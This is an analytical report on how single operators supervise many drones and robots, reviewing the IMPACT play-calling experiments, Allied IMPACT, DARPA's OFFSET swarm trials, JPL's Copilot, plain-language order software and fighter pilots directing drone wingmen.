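People did better with IMPACT on several measures of mission performance. They also needed significantly fewer mouse clicks, rated IMPACT more usable and preferred it. AFRL's summaries of the experiment do not give the size of these differences or mention workload.

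The baseline represented the state of the art at the time, so it was a fair comparison for anyone deciding whether to replace an existing station. It was less suitable for testing plays themselves, because IMPACT also had speech control, vehicle recommendations and checklists linked to plays. An operator who forgot fewer inspections with IMPACT may have done so because of the checklist. In the MUSIM experiment, coupling two drones' cameras had made strikes as fast as plays did, so an aid other than the play can account for much of an improvement.

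The reduction in clicks was also predictable, since a play replaces several commands with one. The mission measures are better evidence, but the same expert interviews shaped both the missions and the plays, so the plays probably suited the tasks unusually well. A stricter test would keep IMPACT's checklists and route planner in both stations and remove only the plays from one. It would also include a few events that the plays' designers had not seen in advance.

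Draper and colleagues conclude that IMPACT supports "effective management of a dozen simulated vehicles". That is reasonable for these missions, but every participant had 12 vehicles throughout, so the results do not show the most that one operator could manage. Participants called 388 plays in 16 hours with IMPACT, about one every two and a half minutes. Idle vehicles patrolled by themselves, so the operator's workload depended heavily on how often something happened at the base, and 20 vehicles at a quiet base might be easier to manage than six at a busy one.

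### Why operators kept to the mouse

IMPACT's operators could call and edit plays with a mouse, a touchscreen or speech. The designers expected them to choose whichever suited the moment, and perhaps to switch partway through a play. But only three of the 388 play calls in the second experiment were spoken, and none used touch. In the first experiment, two people had used speech and one other person had used touch, without ever completing a play correctly.

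The touch targets were too small. In the first experiment, the play icons were circles 6.4 mm across with gaps of 1.6 mm, while the US military's design standard recommends squares of 15.2 mm. Some people had to touch an icon three times before the software responded. For the second experiment, the team enlarged the circles to 7.9 mm, still only about a fifth of the recommended area. The new screen was also larger and tilted slightly lower, which probably made it harder to reach across. Using a mouse takes only a small hand movement and keeps the operator's arm from covering the map.

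One participant in the first experiment thought touch could be "extremely intuitive and quick if implemented correctly". The results are therefore a poor guide to what a better touchscreen could do. But even with one, people who call a play every few minutes for hours may find a mouse less tiring.

The problem with speech was that the software often misrecognized words. The usual measure of this is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. For phrases that IMPACT was supposed to understand, the rate was 22% in the first experiment. The team then changed the software's model of speech sounds and expanded its vocabulary from 84 words to 322, so that people could phrase commands more naturally. In the second experiment the rate was 23%, or 34% including phrases outside the system's grammar.

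If an operator says the five-word command "air surveillance at Point Alpha", and each word independently has a 77% chance of being recognized correctly, the software will get the whole command right just over a quarter of the time (0.77⁵). The true figure was probably higher, because real errors tend to cluster and software can sometimes interpret a command correctly despite a wrong word. Operators still had reason to expect to repeat themselves.

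Giving a command by voice also took several steps. The operator pressed a foot pedal or an on-screen bar, spoke the command, checked what the software had recognised, and confirmed the plan. The text on the bar began to fade after two seconds, although a separate window kept a record.

In the first experiment, correctly completed plays took on average only 2.5 seconds longer by speech than by mouse, though very few people used speech. In the Fort Ord flight demonstration, speech saved time by letting operators skip several menu steps. IMPACT's second version already had a shortcut, the ring of icons that appears when the operator right-clicks on the map, so speech could save less time. The operators were also sitting at a desk with their hands free, whereas speech is most useful to someone whose hands or eyes are busy.

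People did use speech for one job, which was finding information to answer the commander's questions. They got most of it by asking the station aloud, for example, which vehicle could reach the flight line fastest. Several said this was useful, despite the recognition errors. A spoken question saved them from looking up or working out the answer, and if the software misrecognized it, they only had to ask again.

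Speech recognition has improved much since IMPACT, and current language models can accept orders in ordinary wording, so the 23% error rate is no reason to leave speech out of a new station. The preference for a short, dependable action is more likely to last. One participant said that after starting with the mouse, it made no sense to switch.

Having several on-screen ways to call a play seems to have been more useful than having several input methods. Seven of the eight participants used the ring of icons, which was the most common option overall. But two participants called most of their plays from the task manager's checklists, and three others mainly used the panel of play icons. Offering only the ring would have removed the option that these five used most.

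### Spoken plays left unconfirmed

In the first experiment, the people who called plays by speech always confirmed them by clicking the check mark, although they could have said "Confirm". In the second, two people called a play aloud but left its workbook open without confirming the play, and closed it only after calling other plays. These calls took about 14 minutes on average to complete, long enough for a drone at 30 metres per second to fly 25 km. Unless the operator had sent another vehicle, none was dealing with the event during that time.

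Three spoken calls are far too few to estimate how often this would happen, but they show that an experienced person, after a day of training, can give an order and not notice that it had no effect.

Operators may be less likely to make this mistake with the mouse because they are already looking at the workbook, with the cursor close to the check mark, whereas someone who speaks a command can be looking at another screen. Operators may also feel finished after speaking the first command. Security personnel in the first experiment liked speech because it resembled the dispatch calls they make on duty. A colleague who receives such a call will either act on it or ask about it, but IMPACT's software waited for a second command.

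Management by consent can be risky in base defence because doing nothing can be dangerous, though designers often think of it as the cautious choice. These two operators withheld approval unintentionally, whereas the Tornado was lost after a crew approved a launch too readily. IMPACT's monitor was unlikely to help, because an unconfirmed play has no progress to track.

The station could remove the confirmation step for harmless plays, or start them after a short countdown unless the operator objects. With IMPACT's speech recogniser, either change would have left fewer drones forgotten but sent more to the wrong place. If the software misrecognised "Gate 2" as "Gate 3", the confirmation step would be the operator's main chance to notice. The step would matter even more for plays involving weapons.

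A reminder would keep that protection. The station could read back the play and ask for confirmation, then flash the unfinished plan if the operator hadn't answered within 20 seconds. Operators sometimes leave a plan open deliberately while they wait for information, so they would need a way to mark it as on hold, or the reminders would soon annoy them. IMPACT could also list unconfirmed plays beside the active ones, with the time since each call, so that an operator who checked the list would see that no vehicle was watching the boat.

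### Sharing the work with a teammate

In IMPACT's two experiments, one person directed all the vehicles. Frost asked whether that person should also direct a teammate. In her study, 24 people each completed four 30-minute missions. Twelve of them worked with a human teammate and the other 12 with an autonomous one. The operator and the teammate had separate sets of vehicles.

Each participant completed a simpler and a more complex mission under each of two team structures. The "operator-driven" structure followed the model of supervisory control, while in the "role-driven" structure the division of work depended on roles.

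Teams performed better on every measure when the work was role-driven, and people reported a lower workload. This is probably because an operator who hands out the work has to read, judge and assign each task before the teammate can begin, so the teammate waits whenever the operator is busy. Roles settle many of those decisions in advance, much like the "working agreements" that IMPACT's designers had planned for software agents.

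This challenges supervisory control as the model for every part of the job, but it does not show that operators should give up the ability to redirect a teammate. Fixed roles work well when events divide neatly between them. If three boats approach at once and boats are the teammate's responsibility, the teammate will be overloaded while the operator has little to do. It may be sensible to divide the work by role and let the operator override the division, but Frost's comparison did not test that option separately.

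The study found no difference in team performance between people with human teammates and people with autonomous ones. But with only 12 people in each group, it was likely to detect only a very large difference, of more than one standard deviation. The software could therefore be moderately better or worse than a person.

People with human teammates communicated more than those with autonomous teammates, and they rated their teammates as more trustworthy and reliable. The extra messages may have helped build that trust, or people may have found it easier to talk to a person. An operator could still spend time checking on an autonomous teammate that does its share of the work. Checking on vehicles the operator doesn't trust similarly limits fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can control.

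Teammates coordinated through the original version of the task manager. Frost and colleagues report that participants in the team study rated the display between 4.0 and 4.5 out of 5 for its general design, the meaning of its icons, its priorities and how clearly it showed the next steps.

Despite these high ratings, participants found some information too hard to reach, and their requests led to the redesign's progress bars, shared colours and columns. Operators can also click a section of a bar to see only that subtask, and the columns can distinguish several teammates.

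All participants wanted to be able to see their teammate's tasks, but they disagreed about whether the display should always show them. Hiding the tasks behind a button is a reasonable compromise, but an operator may not think to press it when a teammate falls behind. Always showing a small counter of the teammate's overdue tasks could reduce that risk.

### Allied IMPACT at Jervis Bay

In November 2018, researchers from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States took an expanded version of IMPACT, called Allied IMPACT (AIM), to the Autonomous Warrior 2018 exercise at HMAS Creswell, a naval base on Jervis Bay in Australia. *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018*, a set of slides by Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues (2019), presents the results.

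AIM combined 22 components from 14 organisations. One component used an on-screen human figure to brief operators, answer questions and explain the software's recommendations. Another simulated how intruders might behave and recommended where to look for them. A third measured performance during the mission and let the team review it immediately afterwards.

A single operator managed 17 vehicles, of which six were real and the rest simulated. The real ones included air, sea and ground vehicles. The evaluation also involved seven military experts from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, who took part in two kinds of trial:

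| | Live trials | Simulated trials |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 6 | 7 |
| Who operated AIM | An experienced AIM operator | The military experts |
| What the experts did | Watched, commented and rated the system | Ran the mission themselves |
| Missions | Stopping smugglers, protecting a unit, defending a base | One hour with 35 tasks drawn from all three |

The live trials therefore show that a practised operator could use AIM with real vehicles, but not how well the visiting experts would have managed them. Pongracic and colleagues also don't say how many other people launched, recovered or looked after the six real vehicles, and the saving in staff depends on that number.

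Pongracic and colleagues report performance figures that appear to come from the simulated trials. Operators completed more than 92% of the mission on average. They took an average of 100.5 seconds to respond to intruders (standard deviation apparently 28.3 seconds) and 69 seconds to answer the commander's questions (standard deviation apparently 45 seconds). More than 95% of their answers were correct.

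If mission completeness gives the 35 tasks equal weight, 92% means operators left almost three unfinished in an hour. The experts found the workload acceptable, but some lower-value tasks went undone. Dropping a routine inspection to deal with an intruder is good judgement, but it becomes a problem if nobody returns to the inspection or the operator has misjudged which task matters less.

Whether 100 seconds is a good response time depends on the intruder's distance and speed. A boat moving at ten metres per second would travel a kilometre in that time. The slides give no times for another control station or a larger crew to compare with AIM's. All seven experts predicted that AIM could shorten response times, and six predicted that it could reduce the number of operators.

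The experts rated their situation awareness as high. Such ratings are weak evidence because people cannot report what they failed to notice. In FleetScape, where researchers stopped the simulation to question pilots, the pilots often got their drones' status wrong once they had ten.

The team also collected ratings of how observable, predictable and directable AIM was, along with counts of rule violations and the accuracy of weapon engagements. The slides give no separate results for these measures. They report only that trust and the ratings of teamwork between people and software "varied somewhat", probably because the system was immature or the experts did not fully understand it. The first problem calls for better software and the second for more training. One expert said more use was needed "to build proficiency and trust".

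The published evidence on performance is thin for a project of this size. The project achieved more in engineering, where software from five countries worked together and sent commands to different kinds of real vehicles. The NATO demonstrations had shown that even arranging a joint trial was hard.

### What small groups of experts can establish

Experts are valuable participants because they can tell when a scenario is unrealistic or a play would be useless on duty. They are also scarce, so IMPACT's two experiments and the simulated trials at Jervis Bay produced results from only 21 experts, across three versions of the system.

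A small group is good at finding common faults. If a fault affects 30% of users, there is a 94% chance that at least one person in a group of eight will run into it. If it affects 5% of users, the chance is only 34%. Eight experts were therefore enough to reveal that the touchscreen was a poor choice, but could easily have missed an icon that would mislead one operator in 20.

The same eight people can also be enough to compare two stations if the difference is large and consistent. If each person were equally likely to do better with either station, the chance that all eight would do better with the same one would be less than 1%. The chance that at least seven would do so is about 7%, so one exception makes the evidence much less convincing. A more detailed analysis can use the size of each person's improvement, but it still cannot show that other operators would improve by the same amount.

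Opinions are harder to generalise. Six of the seven experts at Jervis Bay said AIM had "great value" for future operations. Even if they had been a random sample of military experts, the share of all military experts who agree could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to nearly 100%. They also gave their views to the people who had built the system, at an event meant to demonstrate it, which may have made them more generous.

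Even participants who had experience of the job had little experience with the station. Training lasted between an hour and about a day, while a real operator would use the same controls for months. Some difficulties, such as remembering the spoken commands, would probably fade with practice. Complacency might get worse as operators became bored by weeks of uneventful patrols, which the participants did not experience. Their performance could therefore be better or worse than that of operators in ordinary service.

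For rare mistakes, the number of hours observed matters as much as the number of people. Suppose operators forget to confirm one play in every 200. At the rate they called plays in the second experiment, this would happen about once in eight hours, or twice in all 16 hours with IMPACT. A reminder that halved the error would reduce the expected number from two to one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. AFRL would need hundreds of hours on each version to test the reminder properly. Automatic logging like that at Jervis Bay could collect much of the data while operators trained.

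## One commander and a swarm of robots

The operator at Jervis Bay directed 17 vehicles, six of them real. Three years later, in November 2021, one commander at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, sent out 74 real robots in 35 minutes during the last of six OFFSET field exercises. OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) was a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A swarm here is a large team of robots that a person directs mostly in groups.

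The robots had to search a mock town, find a "high-value target" and secure it. Printed codes on walls and boxes stood for clues, bombs and enemy fighters. Some of them carried radio beacons that could "neutralise" a robot, which then had to abandon its task until a medic revived it.

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied the commanders of CCAST, one of the two teams that built complete swarms for the programme. Raytheon BBN led the team, and its other members were Oregon State University and SIFT, the company of Playbook's co-developer Christopher Miller.

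### Calling tactics on a model town

The commander worked in an upstairs room with no view of the robots and wore a virtual-reality headset. The headset showed the town as a three-dimensional model that the commander could turn, enlarge and move with two hand controllers. The team chose this over a flat map because many tasks concerned the sides of buildings, or what was above and below.

CCAST's "tactics" are what this report calls plays. Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes minor adjustments, according to Oregon State University. For example, the commander can point at a building and call "Surveil". Software called the dispatcher then looks for nearby drones, some with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof. Each drone plans its own route, and when its battery runs low, another can take over.

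The commander can also specify which robots carry out a tactic, either by naming each one or by giving a label that a whole group shares. Naming each robot gives the most control but takes the longest.

Much of the swarm moved without a separate call for each tactic. The team prepared mission plans in a simulator beforehand, and the commander started each stage by pressing a virtual red button. On the day DARPA's guests came to watch, one plan with eight tactics launched a volley of robots within seconds. If a commander controlled 100 robots individually and each needed ten seconds of attention at a time, the simple fan-out formula would require every robot to operate alone for 16.5 minutes, about as long as a drone's battery lasted.

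The commander still had some control over individual robots. Pointing at one showed its battery, equipment, current tactic and planned route. The commander could stop it, send it to a place, call it home or "nudge" it, which made a blocked drone climb a little and look for a new path. The commander could not fly a drone by hand. There was no live video either, because the team had tried it in earlier exercises and found the pictures too poor and the network too limited. Robots inside buildings were out of contact.

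Positioning a robot precisely was laborious. One commander described placing waypoints within two feet of where an object should be, while allowing for errors in the robot's position and for a route planner that might send it around the whole town. Stick control could have helped with the last metre, but only over a good link. At one point the commanders' picture of the swarm was at least half a minute out of date.

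Another OFFSET interface gave the user even less control over individual robots. In *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022), the user marks where the swarm should gather by drawing on a touchscreen, and the robots spread out to match the drawing. Drawing takes the same effort for ten robots as for 100, but the user does not specify which robot goes where.

### The people around the commander

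Only the commander gave the robots orders through the interface, but many others kept the swarm running. They laid out the robots, changed batteries, ran the dispatcher and watched for danger in the field. A person walked through the launch area with a beacon to revive neutralised drones. Another team member sometimes chose the tactics, and the commander checked and entered them.

Deciding and commanding were therefore partly separate jobs. The other OFFSET team divided the work similarly. According to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), its operator directed the swarm with a laptop and mouse, while a commander followed events on another screen and an engineer looked after the robots' condition. As with IMPACT, the ratio of one person to 100 robots includes only the person giving the orders.

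### How the workload estimate works

Adams and colleagues collected data in 12 shifts. Eight took place at the mock town, and the other four took place in a hotel conference room with simulated robots because it was raining. Two people took turns as commander. Both had helped develop the system, had belonged to the team since 2017 and used the interface for three to eight hours a week.

Every ten minutes or so, the commander rated their workload, stress and fatigue from 1 to 7. Sensors meanwhile supplied data for a continuous estimate, which has five components:

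| Component | Where the figure came from |
|---|---|
| Cognitive | Heart rate, its variability, and changes in noise |
| Physical | Heart rate, breathing rate and posture |
| Speech | How fast, loudly and often the commander spoke, and voice pitch |
| Auditory | Changes in noise |
| Visual | The average from a model of an earlier task |

A chest strap, a microphone and a noise meter took the measurements. Visual workload needs an eye tracker, which would not fit under the headset. For each measured component, a neural network looks at 30 seconds of data and produces a figure. The algorithm gives the components equal weight in a total, which it updates every five seconds. It then converts the total to a scale that runs to 100:

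overall workload = 100 × (measured part + averages for missing parts) / 70.4

The 70.4 is the highest total in the earlier model. Scores of 60 or more count as overload, and scores of 25 or less count as underload. A total of 38 gives a normal score of 54, while a total of 43 gives 61, which is overload. So if the commander's visual workload was five points above the average that the researchers filled in, a score of 54 should have been an overload. An error in that direction is quite possible, because searching a virtual town for dozens of robots is heavily visual work.

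Stress causes the opposite error by raising the heart rate, which the algorithm can wrongly count as physical effort. On the visitors' day, Commander 2 received a physical score of 61 at the start of the shift, which Adams and colleagues say the commander's activity could not explain. The longest overload of that shift lasted three minutes and 35 seconds. Near its start, the physical score was about 63 and the overall score was only 60.6, so a modest correction would have put the overall score back in the normal range.

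The noise meter also kept failing. In the five shifts where it worked at all, it gave good readings only about a fifth of the time. The researchers replaced the other readings with random values from a bell curve based on the good ones, and used these values in both the auditory and the cognitive estimates.

### Half an hour of overload

Adams and colleagues write in their abstract that the estimates crossed the overload threshold "frequently". Overloads occurred in eight of the 12 shifts, but they made up only 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or 3.1%. (The paper gives 3.2%, apparently from dividing by the number of normal estimates.) At five seconds per estimate, that is about half an hour of overload in 17 hours. The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds.

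The shifts differed widely, though not in the way the number of robots would suggest. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

| Shift | Vehicles | Commander measured | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 3 p.m. (hotel) | 26 simulated | 1 | 9.5% |
| 14 November | About 90 real, plus simulated ones | 1 | 0.5% |
| 16 November (visitors' day) | 91 real, later 30 simulated as well | 2 | 7.7% |
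| 17 November, noon | Changed repeatedly as the network failed | 2 | 6.1% |
| 18 November, afternoon (two commanders) | 140 real, 50 simulated | 1 | 0% |

Commander 1 had the highest share of overloads with 26 simulated robots in a hotel, and almost none three days later with a far larger swarm. Part of this difference may come from the measurements, since the microphone was missing a component on 11 November and the researchers filled in an average for speech. But the longest overload also came when few robots were doing anything, on 17 November, when the network was down and Commander 2 was trying to get orders through to 30 simulated vehicles.

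Both commanders attributed their increased workload to picking robots one at a time. Commander 1 felt "red lined" in early shifts that mixed real and simulated drones. The dispatcher would assign either kind, and a real drone taking off by mistake could have hurt the safety crew, so the commander had to pick simulated ones by hand. In Playbook's terms, the order needed a "simulated drones only" constraint, which would have let the software keep choosing the drones.

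In the one shift with two commanders, Commander 1 felt less loaded, but Commander 2 felt more loaded because the two had to keep telling each other what they were doing near the boundary between their areas.

### Should the threshold or the conclusion give way?

If people complete their missions while "overloaded", either the threshold is too low or completing a mission does not show that they were coping. Adams and colleagues took the threshold of 60 from laboratory work in which people supervised a single simulated aircraft. They did not test whether commanders at Fort Campbell made more mistakes above 60.

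The commanders' own accounts also cast doubt on the threshold. Commander 2 had 263 of the 377 overload estimates but did not recall a time when overload affected performance. Commander 1 had far fewer but reported being overwhelmed. The estimates tend to rise when the commander is doing more, so they are useful for finding the hard parts of a shift, but they are much weaker evidence that someone has reached a limit. A short overload may also do little harm if the robots can carry on alone. Adams makes a similar point in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, describing the overloads as lasting "just for a few minutes at a time".

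The conclusion should also be weakened somewhat. Adams and colleagues answer their title's question with "Yes!", and one clear success is enough to show that something is possible. But they do not report how many targets were found or how many orders went wrong, so a reader cannot judge how well the missions went. The figure of 100 also depends on what one counts. After the visitors left on 16 November, Commander 2 deployed 103 different vehicles, but some were simulated and not all were active at once. The shift with the most real robots had two commanders.

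Both commanders were developers who knew the system intimately, so their results don't show how ordinary soldiers would do. Their skill probably helped most when something broke, as when Commander 2 repaired a faulty display mid-shift, where a soldier would have had to call for help. A better test would give the same mission to a dozen trained soldiers with 25, 50 and 100 robots, and record missed events along with workload. Adams's group has since improved how it measures workload, and its method now estimates seven components, according to Oregon State University.

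### A queue of tasks underground

CCAST's commander decided what to do next, but a team led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory gave part of that job to software. The team competed in DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, in which robots searched tunnels and caves for hidden objects. The rules allowed one person to supervise the robots. A pit crew could handle the hardware but could not see the robots' data.

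*Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes the team's assistant, Copilot. Getting four robots ready and into the course took about 60 tasks, such as switching on a robot, starting its software and checking its sensors. Copilot stores how long each task should take and which tasks must come before it. It makes a new schedule about every 1.5 seconds, carries out the tasks it can and displays the rest for the supervisor, each beside the robot concerned. If a task fails, Copilot retries it several times before reporting the failure. Copilot relaxes some deadlines if the schedule becomes impossible.

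Some steps need a person's approval. For instance, Copilot can drive a robot into the cave by itself, but only after the supervisor gives a "Go". This is management by consent, used where a mistake could mean losing a robot.

The first version of Copilot mostly shifted people's work rather than reducing it. They no longer had to remember the checklist, but they had to start many tasks, do parts of them by hand and confirm the results, so the team automated more of the steps. In one run of the final competition, six robots entered the course in five minutes and 31 seconds. In an earlier round without Copilot, each robot had taken more than five and a half minutes on average. The team had also redesigned the rest of the interface and gained experience in between, so the improvement cannot be attributed to Copilot alone. In the other two runs of the final, only the first three robots met the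 goal of one a minute.

Once the robots were exploring, the supervisor spent much of the time judging their reports of possible objects. Checking each report took about 90 seconds in the old interface, and the team's redesign cut this to 15. The team could then set the robots to report less certain finds. This made the search more thorough but left the supervisor about as busy as before, checking nearly six times as many reports in the same total time.

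A queue works well for a start-up procedure, where the designers know the steps in advance, but it helps less with unexpected events. In the last run, the supervisor went back to an older engineering tool to see each robot's risk estimate for the ground around it, which the new interface did not show. The team usually used four to six robots, partly because of the limits of the radio network. Kaufmann and colleagues did not measure the supervisor's workload, so their results do not show whether Copilot would make a larger group of robots manageable.

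### Orders in plain language

Language models offer a different way to reduce the work, by letting the commander say what should happen while software turns the sentence into tasks for the vehicles. On 13 January 2026, the Pentagon opened a competition for such software, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, with up to $100 million in awards. Companies that fail one stage cannot enter the next. The Defense Innovation Unit, which runs the competition with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wants a system that accepts voice, text and touch and works with any maker's vehicles (DIU, 2026). Lt. Gen. Frank Donovan, who heads the warfare group, wants people to command in plain language, "not by clicking through menus or programming behaviors".

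Breaking Defense reports that an ordinary service member should be able to use the system without special training, whereas CCAST's commanders had years of practice. Unlike speech, menus also show users what the vehicles can do. Someone giving spoken commands will sometimes ask for something impossible, and the software has to detect those requests.

One sample order in the guidance to companies is for vehicles to hold position, save their batteries and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". A person would understand this at once, but the software needs the location of Line Bravo and a definition of a threat. The order also omits what the vehicles should do if a threat crosses the line.

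Translating an order is hard to separate from deciding what happens. OpenAI is working with two of the companies competing in a US drone swarm trial. *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter, who said OpenAI's technology would only turn spoken commands into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm or have authority over targets. This limit is sensible, but the translation can still change what the swarm does, for example if the software interprets "threat" as any approaching lorry.

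The competition has not yet produced public evidence of how often such errors happen. DroneDJ's *SpaceX, xAI join secretive $100M drone challenge* (2026) described it as a six-month contest. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the Pentagon announced ten months after the launch that the programme had advanced. It gave no error rates but said it would publish results when the challenge was complete.

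DefenseScoop (2026) reported that a separate Pentagon swarm event, planned for summer 2026, set a minimum of only four drones in the air at once. However, the drones and their software had to come from several companies and complete whole missions by themselves.

Companies are also putting language software into vehicles that soldiers already use. General Dynamics Land Systems plans to add a voice system called Anura to combat vehicles such as the Abrams tank, according to Szondy (2026) in *If I could talk to the Main Battle Tank*. Anura runs without an internet connection, so it could still interpret an order during a network failure like those at Fort Campbell, but sending the order to other vehicles would require a working link.

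### Confirming an order before anything moves

Mironov (2026), in *В России создали систему управления роем дронов с помощью голоса* ("Russia creates a system for controlling a drone swarm by voice"), describes Russian software from a company called Ushkuynik for controlling groups of air and ground vehicles. The operator speaks or types an order, the software checks whether the vehicles can carry it out and divides the mission among them, and the operator then confirms the start. The account comes from Russian state media and includes no test results.

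What the operator sees before confirming matters as much as the confirmation itself, because an order can go wrong at several points:

| Step | Possible error | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to text | "Gate 2" becomes "Gate 3" | The recognised words |
| Text to task | "Threat" includes any lorry | The task, with its conditions spelled out |
| Task to vehicles | A real drone launches instead of a simulated one | The chosen vehicles, highlighted |
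| Vehicles to routes | A drone crosses the helicopter's path | The routes on the map |

Reading the order back catches only the first kind of error. A language model could restate the order correctly and still produce the wrong instructions, so the display should come from the instructions the vehicles will receive. CCAST's interface did something similar. When the commander pointed at part of a mission plan, the interface lit up the vehicles and places involved on the model town.

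But checking takes time. On the visitors' day, Commander 2 issued 14 tactics in about a minute. Checking each for five seconds would have taken 70 seconds. If the software translated 98% of orders correctly, the chance of at least one error among the 14 would still be 25%. CCAST let the commander stop a robot or call it home immediately, which is reasonable because a mistaken "stop" usually does little harm. A language system could do the same and ask for confirmation only for launches, weapons and orders it flags as ambiguous. IMPACT's operators sometimes forgot to confirm spoken plays, so unanswered requests would have to stay visible.

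Conditional orders are harder to confirm. An operator who approves the Line Bravo order at noon may be approving an action that happens at three o'clock, after friendly troops have crossed the line. The vehicles would then be following the order in a situation nobody had approved it for. For anything dangerous, the software should request confirmation again when the condition is met, and the operator needs enough time and information to refuse.

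## Fighter pilots directing drone wingmen

The US Air Force wants fighter pilots to direct uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), while flying and fighting in their own. It has ordered two designs into production, the FQ-42 Vengeance from General Atomics and the FQ-44 Fury from Anduril. Prototypes have a Y in front of the name, as in YFQ-44A. The Air Force wants at least 500 CCA by 2032 and expects the first to enter service around the end of the decade, according to *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026).

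Control of drones from the cockpit is still at the demonstration stage, and people on the ground direct many of the test flights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA* describes an April 2026 exercise in which operators used a ruggedised laptop to upload the YFQ-44A's mission plan and start its automatic taxi and take-off. They could also send the aircraft new orders in flight. Military Times (2026) reports that a YFQ-42A has flown for more than four hours on a ground operator's commands.

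### The October flight

In early October 2026, the pilot of an F-22 fighter directed one YFQ-44A in flight. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) quotes the Air Force as saying that the pilot issued "high-level tactical directives". Software aboard the drone interpreted the directives and carried them out in real time, performing manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Crewed fighters had flown beside both types of CCA that summer without controlling them.

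The Air Force's description, as relayed in Stassis's *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (2026), does not identify the cockpit device or list the directives. On 21 October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 Avenger, another General Atomics drone, over Nevada, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* adds that the tablet worked with GRACE, a computing module that makes it easier to add software to the F-22. The pilot in October 2026 may have used a similar device.

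The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) lists four kinds of command from a later MQ-20 flight. The table compares them with the interfaces in earlier sections.

| Command to the MQ-20 | Closest earlier equivalent | What the software would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Perform a tactical manoeuvre | A micro-play in FLEX-IT | The flying for that manoeuvre |
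| Adjust waypoints | "Manual" control in MUSIM | The flying between the points |
| Fly a combat air patrol, guarding an area | A play | The pattern, and the timing of turns |
| Engage a simulated threat | A play with a weapon in it | The approach and the firing position |

None of the four has the pilot steer the drone by hand. Fighter pilots already fly their own aircraft, manage sensors, assess threats and decide when to fire, so flying a second aircraft manually is "next to impossible" (Tom's Hardware, *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone*). The cockpit controls therefore range from waypoints to playcalling, without the stick-and-throttle mode that FLEX-IT had.

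It is unclear how much the YFQ-44A decided for itself in October. If the pilot ordered a patrol, the software might have chosen the height, speed and direction of each turn, or it might have flown a fixed pattern that engineers had loaded. "High-level directives" could describe either. It is also unclear whether the pilot saw a plan before the drone followed it, how often the pilot had to correct it, and whether somebody on the ground was ready to take over. Without these details, the flight is good evidence that a pilot in an F-22 can send orders to a CCA and get the right kind of behaviour, but much weaker evidence that a pilot can delegate to one in a fight.

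### A tablet or the fighter's own screen

*Autonodyne's Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command demo* (Singsit, 2026) reports a similar demonstration with a different fighter at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The demonstration combined Autonodyne's Bashi tablet with a data link that works beyond line of sight. A radio that needs a direct path to the drone stops working when the drone goes over the horizon or behind a mountain. Relaying the signal avoids this problem but usually adds delay, which is another reason not to steer the drone by hand.

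BAE Systems is exploring a different interface for the Eurofighter Typhoon. Pilots would direct CCA through the aircraft's planned wide-area display, according to Aviation Week's *BAE Systems Exploring Typhoon And CCA Control Concepts*.

A tablet is easier to add to an existing fighter, and several types of fighter could carry the same one. But the pilot may then have to compare enemy aircraft on the fighter's displays with drones on the tablet. Suppose the radar shows two enemy aircraft ten kilometres apart and the pilot wants a drone to follow the northern one. If the tablet shows them at a different scale, or a few seconds late, the pilot could easily pick the wrong one. A single large display could let the pilot select the drone and its target on one map. However, the drone controls would take up space needed for information that keeps the pilot alive, and each change to them would have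 to fit the fighter's own software. Because BAE's design is still a concept, these differences are more a reason to test the two side by side than to choose one.

To use a touchscreen on either device, a pilot needs a free hand and has to look down. Even at a desk, IMPACT's operators gave up on touch, largely because the icons were too small. Pilots wearing gloves in a hard turn would need even bigger icons, which would leave room for fewer commands.

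### Supervising from inside the fight

An IMPACT operator could spend ten seconds checking a proposed route, but a fighter pilot may need that time to avoid a missile. Flying and supervising also tend to demand attention at the same time, because an enemy formation that forces a change of plan for every drone also threatens the pilot's aircraft. The F-22 has one seat, so there is no sensor operator to watch the video. The drones may also be close by, so one that turns the wrong way could hit the pilot's aircraft.

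A pilot racing to intercept an enemy fighter may have little attention left for a drone. In *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026), Maj. Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, describes such a pilot as able to give the drone an order only once every five minutes. At 250 metres per second, the drone would fly 75 km between orders. Search treats the pilot's availability and the link's delays and dropouts as one problem, because a late order has the same effect on the drone whether jamming or a busy pilot held it up.

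When older drones lose contact, they follow fixed, pre-approved actions, so the operator knows roughly where they will go, even if their route home passes through the fighting. Software that finds its own way to carry out an order may be harder to predict. The pilot could attach a lost-link instruction to each order, such as "patrol north of this line, and if you lose contact, leave by the south". Most orders would need a sensible default for this instruction, or the pilot would have twice as much to specify.

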